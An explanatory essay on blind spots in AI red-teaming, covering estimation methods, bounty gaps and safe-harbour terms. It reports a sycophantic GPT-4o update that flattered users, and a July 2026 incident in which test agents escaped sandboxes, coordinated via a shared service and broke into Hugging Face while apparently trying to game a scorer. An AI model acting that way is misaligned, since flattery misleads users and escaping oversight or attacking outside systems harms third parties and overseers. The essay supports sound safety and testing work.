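real success rate = m₁ × h₁ + m₂ × h₂ + …

In the invented example, the red team that concentrated on break-ins had an overall success rate of 3.6%. Weighting its two success rates by how often each kind of attack really occurs gives 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 2%, or 19.8%, which is the correct answer. Multiplying each term by the damage per success would give the expected damage. A red team can therefore spend most of its effort on rare and dangerous failures and still produce a fair estimate if it tries every kind of attack often enough, reports each kind separately and uses testers who succeed about as often as real attackers.

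Finding out m is harder. Kaur thinks that building a collection of real attack traffic should take priority over enlarging the existing benchmarks. Companies have the best data, but a list of banned accounts is inadequate for the reasons above. Trained staff could instead review a random sample of conversations, including those that no detector had flagged. If one conversation in 10,000 involves misuse, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten cases, so staff would have to read a lot to produce a rough estimate. The review would also raise privacy questions, and the reviewers would still miss requests that look harmless.

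A mismatch between attacks and real misuse can also matter when developers use the attacks as training data. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested toxicity detectors on real queries to an open-source chatbot. Detectors trained on existing datasets, mostly from social media, did poorly. These models are old, but the problem resembles the poor transfer that Kaushik and colleagues found after training on adversarial questions. A model trained on AdvBench's blunt requests might likewise learn to refuse certain phrases without learning to avoid the harm.

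A developer may want training data to include many examples of a rare but very harmful request, even if that makes the request more common in the data than in real use. The data also needs to include ordinary requests that resemble attacks, or the model may start refusing those too. WildJailbreak includes 78,710 prompts that look like jailbreaks but have no harmful purpose.

Developers who want realistic tests can also base them on real incidents without matching how often each kind occurs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records how AI agents have failed in deployment and uses those records as starting points for red-team scenarios. It also compares the recorded failure mechanisms with those in automatically generated tests to find which ones the tests leave out. A scenario based on a real incident is at least known to be possible, and testers can vary it in ways nobody has reported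 yet.

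## What goes unprobed

An *unprobed failure* is one that testers spent little or no effort looking for, so a lack of finds is no evidence of safety. If testers did look for a failure and didn't find it, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how common it is likely to be. Tests built from past incidents leave some failures unprobed because they can cover only those that somebody has already noticed.

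Some failures fit neither description because somebody saw signs of them and nobody acted. Calling these failures unprobed would blame the testers for a decision that other people made, so it matters what testing had already covered in each case. The table gives an example of each common reason for a gap.

| Reason for the gap | Example | Related testing or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is paid to look | OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks | Hired firms and private bounties look for them |
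| The instructions omit it | Nobody told OpenAI's staff testers to look for flattery in 2025 | Some testers felt that something was wrong |
| Testers can't recognise it | Models treat speakers of some dialects worse | Researchers compared replies across dialects |
| Judges can't assess it | An English-only rule at Generative Red Team 2 | Singapore's exercise covered regional languages |
| It takes longer than a session | Emotional reliance on a chatbot | OpenAI studied it, but not in its launch tests |
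| Outsiders may not test it | Company terms that prohibit independent safety research | Companies use their own staff and invited testers |
| It needs no attacker | OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026 | OpenAI tested hacking ability and received security alerts |

### Failures outside the bounty

OpenAI's public bounty can pay for safety problems outside its listed categories on a case-by-case basis. The problem must lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second requirement tends to exclude harms that are spread over many conversations, such as a chatbot making lonely people slightly more dependent on it, because it's much harder to name a single fix for that than for a leak.

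Google's AI bounty, launched in 2025, excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still encouraged researchers to report them, but testers who need the money have little reason to look for them.

Despite these exclusions, OpenAI still hires firms to look for jailbreaks and runs private bounties on particular harms, such as biological risks. A failure is more likely to be missed if every programme excludes it.

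### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Even when nobody was attacking it, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's usual checks before a release, which included automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests focused mostly on malicious users, informal chats between the model and experienced staff, and a trial with a small number of users. For the sycophantic update, the automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model.

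None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while but had not told its staff testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A few still said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because the trial results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

The formal tests did not check for sycophancy, but testers came across it in informal chats. They were uneasy but had no agreed criterion for counting what they saw as a finding. Clearer instructions might have helped, although the company would still have had to weigh a few testers' judgement against favourable numbers.

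The trial was also badly suited to catching this failure. OpenAI had just started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of ratings to judge trials. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would probably do well in such a trial.

### Other languages and dialects

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite earlier work showing that most red-team datasets rely on English prompts. They also argue that picturing the threat as a malicious person draws attention away from harms such as bias against dialects. They cite a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models assigned speakers of African-American English more negative stereotypes, less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements than speakers of Standard American English.

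A tester who reads one of those replies may see nothing wrong. The bias becomes visible only when someone sends the same content in both dialects and compares many replies.

Red teaming has covered some failures in languages other than English. Generative Red Team 2 had an English-only rule, but IMDA's testers worked in regional languages from across the Asia-Pacific. They were looking for cultural stereotypes, though, so their results don't show whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in those languages.

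Covering every language would be expensive, since 50 attempts at each of 14 kinds of failure in 20 languages add up to 14,000. Organisers could save money by translating English prompts automatically, but they would miss the slang and situations that only speakers of the language would think of.

### Harm that takes months

The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed gave testers between thirty minutes and two weeks, too little time to observe the full course of a harm that takes three months to develop.

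OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in its first statement about the sycophantic update. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The post also links to a randomised trial on emotional well-being that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. So the company was studying emotional reliance but had not made this research part of the tests that could stop a launch.

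Red teamers could write several months of fictional chat history, give it to the model and see how the model replies. This takes little effort and may reveal that the model becomes more possessive or less willing to disagree, but it can't show how months of such replies affect a person.

To learn that, researchers have to follow real users. If one user in 1,000 came to serious harm within three months, they would have to follow about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. They would also need a comparison group, because some people become lonelier or more depressed without a chatbot. And the results might come too late to help. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a three-month study would typically have lasted longer than the version it started with.

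### Permission to test

Independent researchers could investigate some of these gaps but may risk legal trouble. In 2022, the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, CyberScoop reports. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a *safe harbour* for AI testing, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, explained that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent safety research. Someone who jailbroke ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to study a threat to national security risked a ban or legal action.

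*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argues for outside reporting of AI flaws. The following January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, introduced standard safe-harbour terms for AI research. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations that its terms follow.

According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, an organisation that adopts HackerOne's safe harbor terms promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, to exempt researchers from some restrictions in its terms of service, and to support them if a third party makes a claim. The terms cover attempts to get past safeguards as well as tests for unintended outputs. HackerOne adds that an organisation may not withdraw the protection retroactively and should not decide by itself whether someone acted in good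 faith.

The protection also has gaps. Organisations have to opt in to the AI terms, whereas HackerOne applies its older terms for ordinary security research to new programmes by default. Adopting the AI terms doesn't widen the scope of a bounty. The terms also cover only systems that the organisation owns or controls, which is a serious limit for agents that use other companies' services. OpenAI, for example, requires bounty hunters who test its agents' connections to outside tools to comply with any third party's terms. A test may therefore need permission from every service it involves.

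Companies have a fair reason to be cautious, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Some invite outsiders only on strict conditions. Applicants to OpenAI's biology bounty give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy makes sense for tests involving biological weapons, but it would be much harder to justify for tests of flattery or bias.

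### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The test requires an AI agent to attack a piece of software through a particular vulnerability and capture a *flag*, data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had turned off the usual cyber safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes that were meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other, but they could install software through a shared internal service.

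Agents used this service to leave each other messages, then exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to attack anything outside the test.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks.

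The investigators' explanation fits the sequence of events better. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they still lacked a way to fool it. However, Wijk and colleagues had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They also looked almost entirely at the week of the attack, so the account of earlier events comes from OpenAI.

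OpenAI had tested whether the models could hack, but only after the incident did it create a test of how readily they would compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In that sense the failure was unprobed. But OpenAI's staff had seen signs of it:

- In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other on the internal service. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed this and some forbidden internet access.
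- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the service to communicate and to probe the network. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the service offline. OpenAI then found that they had gained administrator access, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

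An ordinary red-team session would probably not have produced the attack. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The attack also depended on agents sharing discoveries, which repeated tests of a single isolated agent could not have revealed.

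Better prompts also would not have tested the decision to let the run continue. Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-team events, and they argue that red teams should examine the organisation behind a model as well as its outputs. In early July, the OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. A red team could check for this by sending staff a realistic alert and recording who hears about it and whether anyone stops the run.

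### Estimating the unseen from repeats

Testers' findings can contain evidence of how much they have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of species in a forest in the same way. The more species they have caught only once, the more they have probably not caught at all. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these ecological methods to *fuzzers*, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs.

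One common estimate, called Chao1 after the statistician Anne Chao, is:

unseen kinds ≥ (kinds found once)² / (2 × kinds found twice)

If testers have found 10 kinds of failure once and 5 kinds twice, the estimate 10² / (2 × 5) suggests at least 10 undiscovered kinds.

The formula is easiest to understand if every kind is equally easy to find. Suppose there are K kinds, and testers find each one λ times on average, independently of the others. The expected numbers are then:

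- not found: K × e^(−λ)
- found once: K × λ × e^(−λ)
- found twice: K × (λ²/2) × e^(−λ)

Squaring the second line and dividing by twice the third gives K × e^(−λ), which is the first line. In the example, half as many kinds turned up twice as turned up once, so λ is 1 and K is about 27. On average, testers would miss 10 of those kinds, find 10 once, find 5 twice and find the other two or so more often.

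In practice, some kinds are much harder to find than others. Very rare kinds add to the number unseen but hardly affect the number found once or twice, so the true total tends to be higher than the estimate. The estimate is also rough when the counts are small, and in this example its standard error is about 8.

A related method, the Good–Turing estimate, approximates the chance that the next find will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds found only once by the total number of finds. If the testers had 200 finds and had found 10 kinds only once, that chance would be about 5%.

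A developer who recalculates this figure every day and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough will tend to stop on a day when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit that remains valid no matter when the developer decides to stop. The basic version requires test tasks drawn at random from how people will actually use the system, and a way to tell whether each failure is new. The paper also extends the limit to tests with a different mix of tasks and to imperfect automated judges.

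### Why the estimate can miss whole areas

Neither Chao1 nor the Good–Turing estimate can count failures that testers had no chance of finding. If nobody tests a model in Swahili, each estimate will be the same whether the model has no failures specific to Swahili or 500 kinds of them. Böhme accordingly applies his central hypothesis only to undiscovered behaviour within the fuzzer's search space. Li and colleagues' extension to a different mix of tasks also can't provide information about tasks that nobody runs.

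Pay and rules can also distort the estimate of unseen kinds of failure within the areas that testers do cover. If other testers copy five of the ten failures found once, there are now five kinds found once and ten found twice. The estimate falls from 10 to about 1, although nobody has explored anything new.

Paying for only the first example of each kind creates the opposite problem. Testers would have little reason to submit repeats, so nearly every kind would appear only once. If none appeared twice, the formula would divide by zero. The rule is still a good way to discourage mass-produced jailbreaks, but organisers who use it should automatically log every successful attempt, including unpaid ones.

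Böhme's results are somewhat reassuring about testers who learn as they go. He ran a fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. The fuzzer favours inputs similar to those that have already reached new parts of a program, so it wasn't sampling at random, but the estimates still became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. However, a fuzzer makes far more attempts than a human red team, and it reports every success, which human testers might not.

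### What the remedies cost

The easiest improvement is probably to record attempts by area. Organisers could log the topic, language and length of each conversation, and whether the tester acted as an attacker or an ordinary user. Readers could then tell whether an area with no findings had been tested. This takes some extra labelling, and it works only for areas that somebody thought to list. For example, even a complete record at OpenAI in April 2025 could have lacked a category for sycophancy.

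Reserving some attempts for free search, as in the mixed design, would help with that. If organisers set aside 10% of the attempts, a kind of failure that would have had 50 attempts still gets 45, and the limit after a clean result rises only from 6% to 6.7%. The greater burden would fall on the judges, who would have to assess reports that no rubric covers.

Somebody must also have the authority to act on those reports. After the sycophantic update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when user trials look good. If testers feel uneasy about five updates out of 20 and only one has a serious problem, this policy will delay four updates unnecessarily. That seems acceptable if each delay lasts a few days and the extra testing can identify the bad update.

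User reports can cover many more situations than any red team. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy problem within about two days of completing the rollout, partly from user feedback, and began a full rollback the next day. But by then the update had reached the public. Users are also unlikely to report behaviour they enjoy, or harm they notice only months later. OpenAI's plan to let volunteers try some updates early would expose fewer people, but volunteers may be keener on new models than most users.

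Incident data record failures that certainly happened, but only after somebody has suffered from them. The data also depend on disclosure. Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they compared the stolen credentials.

Monitoring can catch some failures before they become incidents. OpenAI says that its current system, which checks agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under its new rules, staff should pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. False alarms will interrupt some harmless research, but losing a few hours of testing is much less harmful than a break-in at another company.
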